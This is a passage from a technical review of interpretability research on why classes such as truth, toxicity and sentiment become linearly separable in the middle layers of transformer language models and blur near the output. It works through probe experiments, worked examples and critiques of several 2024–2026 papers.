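Their evidence from real text is weak. In a set of news articles, annotators had marked 2.1% of event mentions as certainly false, and two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened, not whether the article's statements are true, so an accurate report that a ship did not sink contains a "false" event. Llama 3 8B's behaviour is better evidence. After two false statements about which languages people speak, the model gave the correct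 answer in the next statement a probability about 4.6 times lower than after two true ones.

To see how a truth signal could arise, Ravfogel and colleagues built a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP. Each training sequence has four tokens, such as "France Paris Italy Rome", and the two capitals are either both correct or both random. Knowing which case applies reduces the loss on the last token by up to one bit if half the sequences are correct, and by about 0.08 bits if 99% are.

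In an idealised version of what the trained layer does, it responds to "France" by adding the expected answer, Paris, and subtracting France. It responds to "Paris" by adding the matching country, France, and subtracting Paris:

- France Paris: (Paris − France) + (France − Paris) = 0
- France Rome: (Paris − France) + (Italy − Rome), which doesn't cancel

No terms remain for the true pair, while four remain for the false pair. The hidden states of false pairs are therefore longer, but a linear probe still can't separate them from those of true pairs. Each hidden state is the sum of a part that depends on the country and a part that depends on the city, so the hidden states for France Paris and Italy Rome add up to the same vector as those for France Rome and Italy Paris. Any linear score then has the same total for the two true pairs as for the two false pairs, so it can't be above a threshold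 for both true pairs and below it for both false pairs.

Normalisation makes the classes separable. At the city token, the hidden state consists of the token's embedding, its position vector, and half of the sum above, because attention averages over two tokens. If every term has length 1 and they are all perpendicular, the squared length is 2 for a true pair and 2 + 4 × ¼ = 3 for a false one. Dividing by the length shrinks the position component to 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 in true pairs and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 in false ones. A probe can therefore separate the classes perfectly using only that component, even though the position vector itself does not depend on the country or city.

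The same thing happened when Ravfogel and colleagues let the model learn its own embeddings and attention weights. Probes performed at chance before normalisation and succeeded after it. The model memorised the facts within 1,000 training batches, but its representations became linearly separable by truth only after about 7,500. This order makes sense because the model must learn which capital to predict before it can compare that prediction with the stated capital.

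In four of five training runs of three-layer models, the first layer produced the truth signal at the city token, and the second layer's attention copied it to the next country token, where the model needed it. A probe at the country token would not detect the signal until the second layer, although the first layer had already produced it one token earlier. A class can therefore become separable at one position in a later layer than the one that computed the signal.

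Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia-6.9B. A readable truth signal emerged gradually over many layers, which fits accumulation better than a single decisive step. During training, the AUC of a probe for whether the preceding statements were true rose to 0.83, alongside memorisation and without the long delay seen in the toy model. The probe's AUC on the untrained network was 0.38, well below the 0.5 expected by chance, so these estimates are probably noisy. The toy model shows that next-token training can produce a linear truth signal, but the signal in large models probably develops differently.

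### Tracing a probe's score to its sources

For a direction *v*, the score of a hidden state is *v*·*h*. Since the residual stream is a sum, the score splits exactly into one contribution from the embedding and one from each block:

*v*·*h* = *v*·embedding + *v*·(output of block 1) + *v*·(output of block 2) + …

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, trace these contributions further back. They replace each MLP with a transcoder, which approximates the MLP's output as a sum of a few features that each respond to a fairly specific kind of input. They then build a graph of the features that raised the probe's score on a given prompt. Earlier work had used such graphs to explain why a model predicted a particular next token.

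In Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers, the average toxicity score of toxic prompts rose most steeply at layer 22, and the truthfulness score of true statements at layer 14. Yet two of the most informative toxicity features were in layer 0, the first layer. One responds to insults about people's intelligence and the other to strong expletives and slurs. Much of the evidence of toxicity is therefore available well before the layer where the score rises most.

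The steepest rise in the score is weak evidence of where a class becomes separable. Palit and colleagues track only the average score of the positive class, so the score of non-toxic prompts might rise at the same layer. Hidden states also tend to get longer with depth, which can increase the score without improving the ratio of gap to noise. The early features are better evidence of where the separation starts.

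For other labels, some of the features may not track the label itself. One feature appeared in the graphs of 71 prompts that required reasoning and none that required only recall, but it responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual", so it may detect the format of the questions. A supposed detector of falsehood responds to place names, which true statements about cities also contain. For sentiment, the most informative feature was active in 87 of 100 cases and responded almost equally to positive and negative reviews. Palit and colleagues suggest that judging a film review depends on combining information across the sentence, which a list of individual features captures only partly.

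They also removed features and measured the effect on both the probe's score and the model's next token. For toxicity, the score started at 102.5, and for truthfulness at 41.9:

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the next-token graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
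| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that separate circuits represent the concept and choose the next token. The first two rows support this for toxicity, but the third complicates it because removing the shared features lowered the toxicity score slightly more than removing the probe's own features did, and nearly eliminated the truthfulness score. Much of the truth signal seems to come from features that the model also uses to predict tokens. We'd expect this if training separates true from false statements because doing so improves prediction.

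At layers where the toxicity probe was more accurate, fewer features accounted for most of the influence on its score, so the score doesn't always depend on many small, equal contributions. Because the method divides only the MLPs into features, it can't describe attention's contribution in the same detail.

### More than one rise

Separation can rise and fall more than once across the layers. Henry divides each curve of *S* at its local minima and calls each segment around a peak a concept allocation zone. Across 35 models and seven concepts, he found an average of 2.2 zones per concept. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the separation of texts by temporal order peaked at a relative depth of 0.17 and again at 0.5.

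The average probably overstates how often a distinct second rise occurs. A peak counts if it stands out by as little as 0.5% of the curve's maximum, and sampling noise could easily produce a bump of that size. In GPT-2 XL, raising the threshold to 10% reduces the number of zones from ten to seven, or one per concept. The zones also cover every layer by design, and one spans all 48 layers of GPT-2 XL, so a zone doesn't locate the computation that separates the classes.

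When a concept had two peaks, the directions separating the classes at those peaks were quite different. Their average cosine similarity ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 across concepts, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. Henry leaves open whether the model has two representations of the concept or one that gradually rotates.

Later blocks could also produce these cosines by adding to the early difference between the class means without erasing it. Suppose the early difference has length 1 and stays in the residual stream, and later blocks add a perpendicular difference of length *k*. The cosine between the early and late directions is then 1/√(1 + *k*²), which is 0.41 for *k* = 2.2 and 0.12 for *k* = 8.3.

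Henry also tested two ideas about where concepts form. The first was that early peaks reflect individual words and late peaks reflect their combined meaning. If so, the early directions should lie closer to the embeddings of related words, but the cosines were about 0.02 at both depths. The second was that concepts form in a similar order in different models. The median rank correlation with the average order was 0.05 when he used the highest-scoring zone as each curve's main peak and 0.43 when he used the tallest peak. These results give little support to the idea that each concept has its own characteristic depth.

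### The peak in intrinsic dimension

Another approach is to study how the overall shape of the hidden states changes with depth, without using labels. One property of that shape is its intrinsic dimension, the number of independent coordinates needed to describe a set of points locally. For example, a curve through a 4,096-dimensional space has an intrinsic dimension of 1 because one number specifies a position along it.

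Researchers can estimate the intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring points. In *d* dimensions, the number of points within a radius *r* grows in proportion to *r*ᵈ. To include twice as many neighbours, the radius has to double along a line, but grow by 41% on a flat surface and only 7% in ten dimensions. A smaller increase therefore indicates a higher dimension.

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024), Cheng, Doimo and colleagues applied this method to the hidden state of the last token in thousands of 20-token text fragments. They tested five models, each with 32 layers and about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The intrinsic dimension was in the tens, far below the 4,096 available, and had a clear peak across the layers. In most of the models, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was largely over by layer 20. In OPT-6.7B,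 it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23.

Two controls suggest that the peak reflects language processing. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens in the texts, which preserves word frequencies but destroys grammar and meaning, the dimension stayed low at every layer. Untrained networks also showed no peak, and in Pythia the peak grew during training.

Linear classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and the toxicity of comments reached nearly their full accuracy within the peak and stayed there afterwards. So did small nonlinear probes for disrupted word order and implausible sentences. Meanwhile, sentence length became harder to recover. For four of the models, this overlap is weaker evidence of a link than it seems, because the peak covers around 40% of the network and many curves would level off there anyway. OPT gives stronger evidence, since its peak came later and its probes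 also levelled off later.

An earlier peak also correlated with better next-token prediction (the rank correlation between the start of the peak and the prediction error was 0.65). But the 15 data points come from testing five models on three sets of texts, so this is effectively a comparison of five models.

The peak in intrinsic dimension can occur alongside the dip in prompt entropy that Skean and colleagues found in the middle layers of Pythia-410M. Prompt entropy describes the tokens within a single prompt, while intrinsic dimension compares the last tokens of different texts, so the tokens within a prompt can become more concentrated while different texts become more varied.

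Brain scans support the view that the peak in intrinsic dimension is a real stage of processing. In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) used scans of three people who each listened to about 20 hours of podcasts, and fitted a linear map from each layer's hidden states to the brain activity. In three sizes of OPT and in Pythia-6.9B, the layers that predicted brain activity best also tended to have the highest intrinsic dimension (correlations of 0.85 to 0.96). The peak moved during Pythia's training and settled at layer 13, where the brain predictions were also best, so it is not just a consequence of a layer's position in the network.

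One weakness is that one of the two linear measures of dimension had no correlation with the brain predictions in Pythia (−0.05). The study also shares an author with the original one, and predicting brain activity isn't the same as separating labelled classes. Some contrary evidence comes from preliminary results by Valeriani and colleagues, cited by Cheng and colleagues, which placed the most meaningful representations in the low-dimensional valley after the peak. That work averaged over tokens and classified each text by its nearest neighbours, so the choice of measure could explain the difference.

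Even if the peak in dimension is a reliable landmark, it doesn't explain why the classes separate. More dimensions give a probe more directions to use, but the extra variation may have nothing to do with the label. In image models, lower-dimensional clouds of representations are usually easier to separate linearly. More likely, analysing a text both adds dimensions and makes many of the text's properties readable by a probe. To test whether the dimensions themselves matter, researchers would have to restrict them during training and see whether the classes still separated.

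### Does the architecture force classes to be linear?

None of this explains why a flat boundary in particular should separate the classes. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the architecture requires one. Once its attention weights are set, an attention block copies information using a fixed matrix, and the unembedding is a fixed matrix too. Suppose one of these matrices has to pass on that a text is about France. Its readout is *w*·*h*, where *h* is the hidden state and *w* is a fixed vector, so every hidden state that requires the same output must have the same value of *w*·*h*, whether the text mentions Paris or Marseille. The information must therefore lie in directions that don't depend on the context.

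The theorem applies only to features that a linear interface can already decode. It shows that these features have a consistent linear form, which nearly restates the assumption. It doesn't show that a model must make joy or truth linearly readable. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features the model uses in nonlinear ways, such as in determining which tokens to attend to, may not have this form. An MLP can also use a feature that no flat boundary separates, as the example with two neurons showed.

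Their experiment supports a more modest claim, that a model with a nonlinear output layer can solve a task without making the answer fully linear. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, but replaced its linear output layer with an MLP. The network got about 95% of the answers right, while a linear probe on the same hidden states got only about 20%. That is still far above the 1% expected by chance, so the hidden states had some linear structure. With other random seeds, the network arranged the numbers in a circle and the linear probe succeeded.

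They also found that the name of a class can indicate its direction. The best attention head in LLaMA3-8B classified 52% of emotional sentences correctly when the hidden states of six emotion words were used as directions, compared with 17% by chance. A typical head would do worse, but the method needed no labelled sentences to find the directions.

The argument doesn't explain why the classes separate at a particular depth. Every layer has an attention block that reads the residual stream through a linear interface, so the theorem applies equally to layer 3 and layer 30. The unembedding reads only the last hidden state, so if it were the main source of linear structure, separability should peak at the output, as it did in ResNet-50.

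Linear interfaces determine, at most, the layer by which a label must be linear. For attention to copy a label from one token to another in a linear form, the label must already be linear at the first token. In the three-layer truth models, the signal was therefore readable at the city token by the end of the first layer, before the second layer copied it. How early a label can become linear depends on the computation it requires. A slur is evidence of toxicity by itself, and Gemma-2-2B has features for slurs in its first layer. To judge whether Paris is the capital of France, a model has to combine the two names, recall the right answer and compare it with the one in the text.

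## What do the last layers do that could blur the classes?

The most common explanation for the late decline is that the last layers only prepare the next token, so a label that doesn't affect that token is no longer kept in the hidden state. Other proposals are that the late layers delete features that are no longer useful, rotate the hidden states, or compress them into fewer dimensions. All of these changes could happen together, and most of the evidence for them comes from experiments that didn't measure class separation.

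### What the training loss rewards

During training, the loss at each position depends only on the next token:

loss = −log(probability the model gives to the actual next token)

Suppose a model reads these three texts:

| Text so far | Mood | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| They got engaged and danced all | Happy | night |
| She laughed as she blew out the birthday | Happy | candles |
| He failed the exam and cried all | Sad | night |

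To predict well, the model has to produce similar scores after the first and third texts, and very different ones after the second. If the last hidden state contained only what the prediction requires, the two states before "night" would lie close together, and the state for the second text would lie far from both, even though one of them is also happy. The hidden states would then be grouped by next token and no longer by mood.

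Attention at later positions can also use the representation of mood in earlier layers, so the mood at "engaged" can help the model predict words a paragraph later. This use declines towards the output and is gone at the last layer. Attention in the last layer reads the previous layer's states, and no attention block reads what the last layer adds, so the last layer's output at a position affects only the prediction at that position.

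Even when keeping the mood doesn't lower the loss, it stays in the residual stream unless a block cancels it, so training would favour removing it only if it does some harm. It can do harm because the unembedding has far more rows than columns, so almost any component of the hidden state changes the scores of some tokens. Suppose the right probabilities are 88% for "night" and 12% for "day" in both happy and sad texts, a score gap of 2. If leftover mood widens the gap to 3 in happy texts and narrows it to 1 in sad ones, the average loss rises from 0.365 to 0.419. Training would then favour weights that remove the mood or move it into directions that barely affect the scores, though only removal would make the classes less separable.

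Mood often affects the next token too, since happy texts tend to continue with happy words. If the explanation is right, the same label should fade more when the next token doesn't depend on it, but not every label has to fade.

### The same fact before different next tokens

Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, came close to testing this prediction. They gave Llama models prompts about chemical elements and tried to recover each element's group, its column in the periodic table, from the hidden state of the last token. Some prompts stopped just before the fact, as in "The group of Mg is". Others asked a question, such as "What is the group of Mg?", and a model would typically begin its answer with a word like "The". For each layer, they fitted a linear probe to predict the group number and measured its R², the share of the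 variation in group numbers that it explained on held-out prompts.

In the later layers, R² was much lower for the questions than for the unfinished sentences, and the gap widened with depth. Both prompts require the group number, but only the unfinished sentence requires it as the next token. The drop was larger in smaller models.

The two kinds of prompt also differ in wording and in their last token, so the next token may not be the only cause. Another of their comparisons avoids most of this problem by using only unfinished sentences, half to be completed with the group and half with the atomic number. Probes recovered the group equally well from both halves in the early and middle layers. In the later layers, the probes did much worse on the sentences to be completed with the atomic number.

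These two results are the best direct evidence for the next-token explanation, but they cover one property of one set of objects, and the label is a number rather than a class. Each element also appears in 11 differently worded prompts. If prompts about magnesium fall in both the training and test data, a probe can identify magnesium and output the group it learned in training, so the late drop may partly reflect the element becoming harder to identify. That would still fit the explanation, because the model no longer needs the element's identity once it has the answer. The comparisons can't show that next-token training causes the drop, since all the models had the same training objective.

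### Separability and alignment

In few-shot classification, the prompt contains several labelled examples, such as film reviews followed by "Sentiment: positive" or "Sentiment: negative", and then one more review without its label. The label is the next token, so if the next-token explanation is right, the classes should stay separable through the last layers. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) studied this case in seven Llama and Gemma models, using six datasets and usually eight examples per prompt.

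They distinguish between how separable the classes are and how well the separation lines up with the output. For two labels, A and B, they define *S*(*u*) as the share of hidden states on the correct side of a flat boundary that passes through the origin at right angles to the direction *u*. The largest value over all directions is the maximum separability, *S*\*. Their theorem is:

accuracy of the model's own answers ≤ *S*\*

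To prove this, let *E*_A and *E*_B be the rows of the unembedding for the two label tokens. If the model could output only these tokens, it would choose A whenever (*E*_A − *E*_B)·*h* was positive. This rule defines a flat boundary through the origin, so it can't be more accurate than the best flat boundary. Allowing the model to output other tokens also can't make it more accurate.

Accuracy reaches *S*\* if two conditions hold:

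- For every input, at least one of the two labels scores higher than all other tokens.
- *E*_A − *E*_B points in the direction that separates the classes best.

To see how much the second condition matters, suppose the class means are 4 apart and the points have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The best boundary is 97.7% accurate. If *E*_A − *E*_B is 60 degrees away from the best direction, the model's choice between the labels is 84% accurate, and at 80 degrees it is 64% accurate. A probe trained on the same hidden states would get 97.7% in both cases.

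In Llama2-70B, probe accuracy at the last prompt token rose quickly in the early layers and then levelled off. Alignment with the output was low during this rise and surged afterwards. For film reviews, the change was visible between layers 20 and 21 of 80. A leading direction of variation corresponded to unrelated tokens at layer 20, but at layer 21 its second most probable token was "negative". The other six models had the same two stages.

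In this experiment, the later layers substantially reorganised the hidden states, but the classes stayed about as separable as before. The next-token explanation predicts this plateau, rather than a decline, when the label is about to become the next token.

Results from prompts without examples fit the explanation less well. Without examples, the model's accuracy was about 80 percentage points lower, so it hardly ever gave the right label as its next token. Yet Yang and colleagues found only a small difference in separability, so a label can evidently remain readable even when the model isn't about to output it. The test is weak, though, because the prompts still ended in "Sentiment:" or a similar cue, so the label probably affected the next token anyway.

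### Two kinds of attention head

Yang and colleagues link separability and alignment to different kinds of attention heads. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one. An induction head attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. In the prompt "I don't like it. Answer: negative. I like it. Answer:", an induction head at the last colon attends to "negative", because that word followed the earlier colon. It can then copy information about the label into the current hidden state.

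To test the roles of these heads, they set the outputs of the 10% of heads that best matched each pattern to zero:

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Effect on separability | Effect on alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | | |
| Random heads | 79.1% | Negligible | Negligible |
| Previous-token heads | 33.1% | Large drop | Mainly reduces the gap between class means along the output direction |
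| Induction heads | 2.5% | Little change | Large drop on every measure |

The 2.5% accuracy is far below what guessing among the labels would give, since the datasets have only two to six labels. Without induction heads, the model was probably outputting tokens that weren't labels, which violates the first condition for equality.

The result for previous-token heads is harder to interpret. A model uses these heads to process almost any text, for example to join the pieces of a word, so removing many of them may impair its performance in general. The random control doesn't rule this out, because it matches the number of heads removed but not their importance.

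Yang and colleagues also found that, after the surge in alignment, most layers kept the directions that corresponded to label words and dropped unrelated ones. In the last few layers, however, the label directions faded, unrelated ones returned, and the accuracy of the logit lens fell slightly.

This reversal is the most direct observation of late layers acting on a label's directions, but neither the next-token explanation nor the deletion of unneeded features accounts for it, because the label was what the model had to output. Yang and colleagues suggest that it occurs because late layers tend to encode frequent, uninformative tokens. However, their method checks whether a direction from one layer still lies in the space spanned by the next layer's hidden states, so a label that had moved to new directions would also seem to have faded. The fall in logit-lens accuracy reflects weaker alignment,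 which can happen without any loss of separability.

### The four-stage account

The idea that late layers delete features comes from an earlier proposal. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers of GPT-2 and Pythia models or swapped neighbouring ones. The models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy, except when the change affected the first layer or, in Pythia, the last. From this and other measurements, they proposed that language models work in four overlapping stages:

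1. **Detokenization:** the first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. **Feature engineering:** the model builds features of the text, and probes become more accurate, but the logit lens makes little progress towards the final prediction.
3. **Prediction ensembling:** from about the middle, many components jointly turn the features into candidate next tokens.
4. **Residual sharpening:** the last layers remove obsolete features that add noise to the prediction.

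Classes such as joy and anger would separate in the feature-engineering stage and might blur during residual sharpening. The main evidence for sharpening is a count of two types of neuron in the MLP blocks. When active, each type strongly changes the scores of a small set of tokens, with prediction neurons raising them and suppression neurons lowering them. Prediction neurons were most common at a relative depth of about 0.85, and suppression neurons outnumbered them in the last few layers. The MLP blocks' output vectors were also longest near the end, so the blocks there change the hidden state a lot.

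Lad and colleagues identified suppression neurons by their effect on tokens, and a neuron that lowers the score of "Tuesday" may not change the direction for joy. They say only that these neurons "may work to delete previously constructed features", and that they might instead rule out invalid tokens or adjust the model's confidence. In some Pythia models, the logit lens's predictions became less certain in the last layers, which fits an adjustment of confidence better than sharpening. Researchers could test for deletion by switching off the suppression neurons and checking whether a newly trained probe separates the classes better in the next layer.

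Later work has confirmed that the last layers shift from representing features of the text to representing predictions, but not that they delete those features. The surge in alignment that Yang and colleagues found is one example, and experiments with months give more direct evidence.

### Changing the month

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, used prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from March is", with 144 combinations of month and interval. Choosing only among the 12 months, Llama 3.1 8B got 95% right, Mistral 7B 85% and Qwen 2.5 7B 70%.

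They then tried to change the answer in two ways. To change the input, they took the average hidden state for "March" at a given layer, subtracted it from the average for another month, and added the difference to the hidden state at "March". To change the prediction, they did the same at the last token, but grouped the averages by the month the model was about to output. They measured how far each change moved the scores towards the new answer.

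Changes to the input worked in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and changes to the prediction worked in the last third. Changing the interval instead of the month gave the same early pattern.

When an intervention on "March" fails late in the model, later blocks no longer use the month from its own position, because attention has already passed on the information needed for the answer. "March" may still be represented there. In the last layer the intervention has to fail, since no attention block remains to carry the change to the last token. Changes to the prediction fail in early layers because attention hasn't yet brought the month and interval to the last token.

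The handover can also come much earlier. In Llama-3.1-70B, Lei and Cooper changed the atomic number the model gave by replacing the hidden state at the word "element" at layer 20 of 80. Beyond layer 30, the model began to output tokens that weren't numbers.

Haim and McNamee then separated the direction of a hidden state from its length. Changing only the direction at the last token still changed the prediction in the last third of the layers. Changing only the direction at an input token did not change the prediction at any layer, and neither did changing only the length at either position. They also compared tokens from Wikipedia passages. In the late layers, tokens whose hidden states pointed in similar directions had similar next-token predictions, while the straight-line distance between the states had no stable relationship with the predictions. They conclude that late hidden states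 encode the prediction in their angles, and information about the token and its context in their lengths.

The conclusion about angles is well supported. The failure to change the prediction through length has a simpler explanation, at least at the very end, where the final normalisation removes the original length before the unembedding, so it can't affect the scores. In earlier layers, length affects only how strongly later updates can turn the state. Length doesn't track the prediction, but this doesn't establish that the model uses it to store context.

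If angles in the late layers follow the next token, then the representations of two joyful texts with different continuations should point in different directions, as in the example of "night" and "candles". But Haim and McNamee didn't train probes for labels like joy, so joy might still be readable along some other direction. They also tested their interventions on only one task.

### How far the last layer turns the hidden states

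In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) measured the angle between each token's hidden states before and after every layer. In Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, each middle layer turned a typical hidden state by about 26 degrees, while the first and last layers each turned it by nearly 90. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer turned it less, but the angles for the first and last layers stayed about the same. Qwen-2.5 models gave similar results. In OPT models, however, the last layer's average angle was not large.

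An angle of nearly 90 degrees implies a drastic change to the hidden state. To turn the state by 26 degrees, an update at right angles to it has to be about half as long as the state. To turn it by 85 degrees, the update has to be more than 11 times as long as the state, or it has to cancel most of the state.

Part of this turn probably comes from the final normalisation rather than the last layer's blocks. Liu and colleagues took the hidden states from the Hugging Face library, which applies this normalisation to the last one for Qwen-2.5 models and probably for Pythia. The normalisation multiplies each coordinate by its own learned weight, so it can change a hidden state's direction as well as its length. For example, weights of 0.1 and 2 move a hidden state from (10, 1) to (1, 2), which turns it by 58 degrees.

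A large turn also need not affect how well the classes separate. Adding (0, 0, 30) to hidden states at (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0) turns each of them by 86 degrees but leaves them 2 apart. So the angles are good evidence that the last step differs from those before it, and a reason to expect a probe from an earlier layer to work poorly on the output. They don't show whether a new probe would find the classes any harder to separate.

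### Do the late layers compress?

Papers often describe the late layers as compressing the hidden state to what is needed to predict the next token. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe them this way in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, after finding that the distances between a prompt's tokens become more tree-like at the end of ten models. To measure this, they take any four points, pair them in all three possible ways, and add the two distances in each pairing. The two largest sums are equal in a tree, so the departure from a tree is half the difference between them, divided by the largest distance in the set.

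In Qwen2.5-7B, the median ratio fell from about 0.995 in the middle layers to between 0.55 and 0.68 in the last layer. But the triangle inequality limits the ratio, as defined, to at most 0.5, so either the formula or the values must be wrong. The paper presents compression as an interpretation of the trend but doesn't test it. Even if the trend is real, a set of points can become more tree-like without occupying fewer dimensions.

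The participation ratio measures the number of dimensions more directly. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the hidden states along their principal components, then:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Ten equal variances give a ratio of 10. If one is 100 times as large as each of the other nine, the ratio is only 1.2.

Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, computed this ratio for eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In all eight, it was lowest in the middle layers and rose again in the final ones. A related measure based on entropy did the same. This contradicts the claim that late layers generally compress. Other studies that used the same formula, apart from scaling, found different patterns:

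| Study | Hidden states compared | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues, eight models | All tokens of 100 instructions | Ratio rises |
| Yang and colleagues, Llama2-70B, no examples in the prompt | Last token of each prompt | Ratio rises |
| Yang and colleagues, Llama2-70B, eight examples in the prompt | Last token of each prompt | Ratio falls |
| Haim and McNamee, three models | Full stops at the end of different passages | Ratio roughly stable |

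Variety in the next tokens could explain much of the disagreement. With examples in the prompt, the next token is nearly always one of a few label words, so the hidden states can concentrate along a few directions. The tokens of 100 different instructions have many different continuations, so the states that predict them have to spread out. Grouping hidden states by next token would then compress them in one dataset and expand them in another. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues found that the ratio fell further as they added examples to the prompt. None of these studies varied the range of next tokens while keeping the texts the same, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

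The ratio can also rise in the late layers without any new variation, if a few very large components dominate the middle layers and then shrink. Chakraborty and colleagues report that their conclusions held after they reduced the weight of unusually large coordinates, so this explanation is less likely for their data.

If the late layers add variation on ordinary text, they could lower distance-based scores such as Henry's *S* without removing any information about the label.

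### Explanations attached to a falling curve

Many papers find that a score falls in the late layers and attribute the fall to specialisation, without an experiment that could show otherwise. Di Cicco's suggestion that the last layers shift from meaning to token prediction is one example, and *Emotion2Skill* is another. *Emotion2Skill* had Qwen3-8B write stories about 27 emotions, averaged the hidden states for each emotion to obtain a direction, and assigned each online comment to the emotion with the closest direction. Accuracy peaked at 37.2% at layer 24 of 36, fell to 33.6% at layer 26, and recovered to 35.1% at layer 28. The paper suggests "layer-specific specialization" as a reason for the uneven accuracy across layers.

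The test stopped at layer 28, a relative depth of 0.78, so it missed the layers where next-token prediction should matter most. Accuracy also dipped by 2.6 points between layers 18 and 20, well before the peak, so a change of a few points between neighbouring layers may have nothing to do with the output. The directions came from the model's own stories, so accuracy could also fall because the model represents emotions in the stories and the comments along increasingly different directions, even if a probe trained on the comments would separate the emotions just as well.

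## Is the late blur a loss of information or an effect of how it is measured?

A probe's accuracy can fall near the output because the label has become harder to recover, or because the probe's weights no longer match the directions that carry it. Rotation can only cause a mismatch. Suppose a late layer does nothing but rotate, stretch and shift the hidden states, so that *h′* = *Ah* + *b*, where *A* is an invertible matrix. For any probe with weights *w* and offset *c* on the old states, let *w′* = *A*⁻ᵀ*w* and *c′* = *c* − *w′*·*b*. Then:

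*w′*·*h′* + *c′* = *w*ᵀ*A*⁻¹(*Ah* + *b*) + *c* − *w*ᵀ*A*⁻¹*b*

= *w*·*h* + *c*

The new probe gives every input the same score as the old one, so the best linear accuracy stays the same.

Real transformer layers are nonlinear, so they can reduce linear separability, but they hardly ever destroy information in the strict sense. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token. The proof covers decoder-only transformers with smooth activation functions and random initial weights, and billions of comparisons in six real models found no exception. If the text determines the label, then so does the last token's hidden state. The states may still differ too little, or in too complicated a way, for a probe to use. "Loss" here can therefore only mean that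 a simple classifier trained on a limited number of examples no longer recovers the label.

### Three ways to blur two classes

If two equally large classes have means 4 apart on the first axis and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the best boundary between them is 97.7% accurate.

In the first case, a late layer rotates all the hidden states by 90 degrees, so the classes differ on the second axis instead of the first. The frozen probe still uses the first axis, where the classes are now identical, and its accuracy drops to 50%. A retrained probe uses the second axis and reaches 97.7% again. Smaller rotations lower the frozen probe's accuracy much less, and it is still 96% after a rotation of 30 degrees.

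Now suppose that the layer leaves the class means unchanged but adds variation related to the next token, with a standard deviation of 3 along the first axis. Variances add, so the total standard deviation along that axis grows to √(1 + 9) ≈ 3.2, and the frozen probe's accuracy falls to about 74%. If another coordinate holds an exact copy of the added variation, a retrained probe can subtract it and return to 97.7%. If the copy has its own noise, with a standard deviation of 1, the best probe subtracts 90% of the copy and reaches 93%. If no other coordinate holds a copy, retraining doesn't help.

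Finally, if the layer moves the class means together until they are 1 apart and leaves the noise unchanged, accuracy falls to 69%. No linear probe on that direction can do better.

| Change | Gap along the old direction | Spread along it | Frozen probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 90-degree rotation | 0 | 1 | 50% | 97.7% |
| Added variation, with an exact copy elsewhere | 4 | 3.2 | 74% | 97.7% |
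| Added variation, with no copy | 4 | 3.2 | 74% | 74% |
| Smaller gap | 1 | 1 | 69% | 69% |

In the last case, the label may be lost on that direction but still be readable from another. *Refit the Probe* gives an example in which the network writes the label *y* into two coordinates, so that *h* = (*y*, *y*). Setting the first to zero ruins a probe that relied on it, but a new probe can use the second with no loss of accuracy.

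### Moving a probe without retraining it

Frozen probes often work better after a rotation than the 90-degree example suggests. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged, at the same layer, to further-trained versions of those models. The further training had rotated the direction between safe and unsafe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the AUC on the main test set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. In the distilled models, rotation alone should have left the probes with 82% to 86% of the class separation, but they kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation was into directions along which the prompts barely varied, so it added little noise to the scores.

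The same method works between layers. In Gemma-3-27B, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* found that preference probes trained on any layer after about the 26th worked well on the other layers up to the 59th, while probes from early layers did badly there. So there is little sign that the direction for this label rotates much across the late layers, at least until shortly before the output. The angles that Liu and colleagues measured between successive hidden states describe the whole vector, so they don't contradict this.

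Most of the frozen probes' shortfall can come from a mismatch even when some of the signal has also weakened. *Represented but misread* (2026) applied probes trained on base models to their post-trained versions in six model families, and compared them with probes retrained on the post-trained models. The comparison used *d′*, the gap between the classes in standard deviations (4 in the worked example). When the label was a text's authorship, the frozen probes' deficit at the last prompt token grew with depth, reaching 0.7 to 1.9 on average in the upper third of the layers. The retrained probes still recovered the labels, but in four of the six families they did less well than probes trained and tested on the base model, for at least one set of texts.

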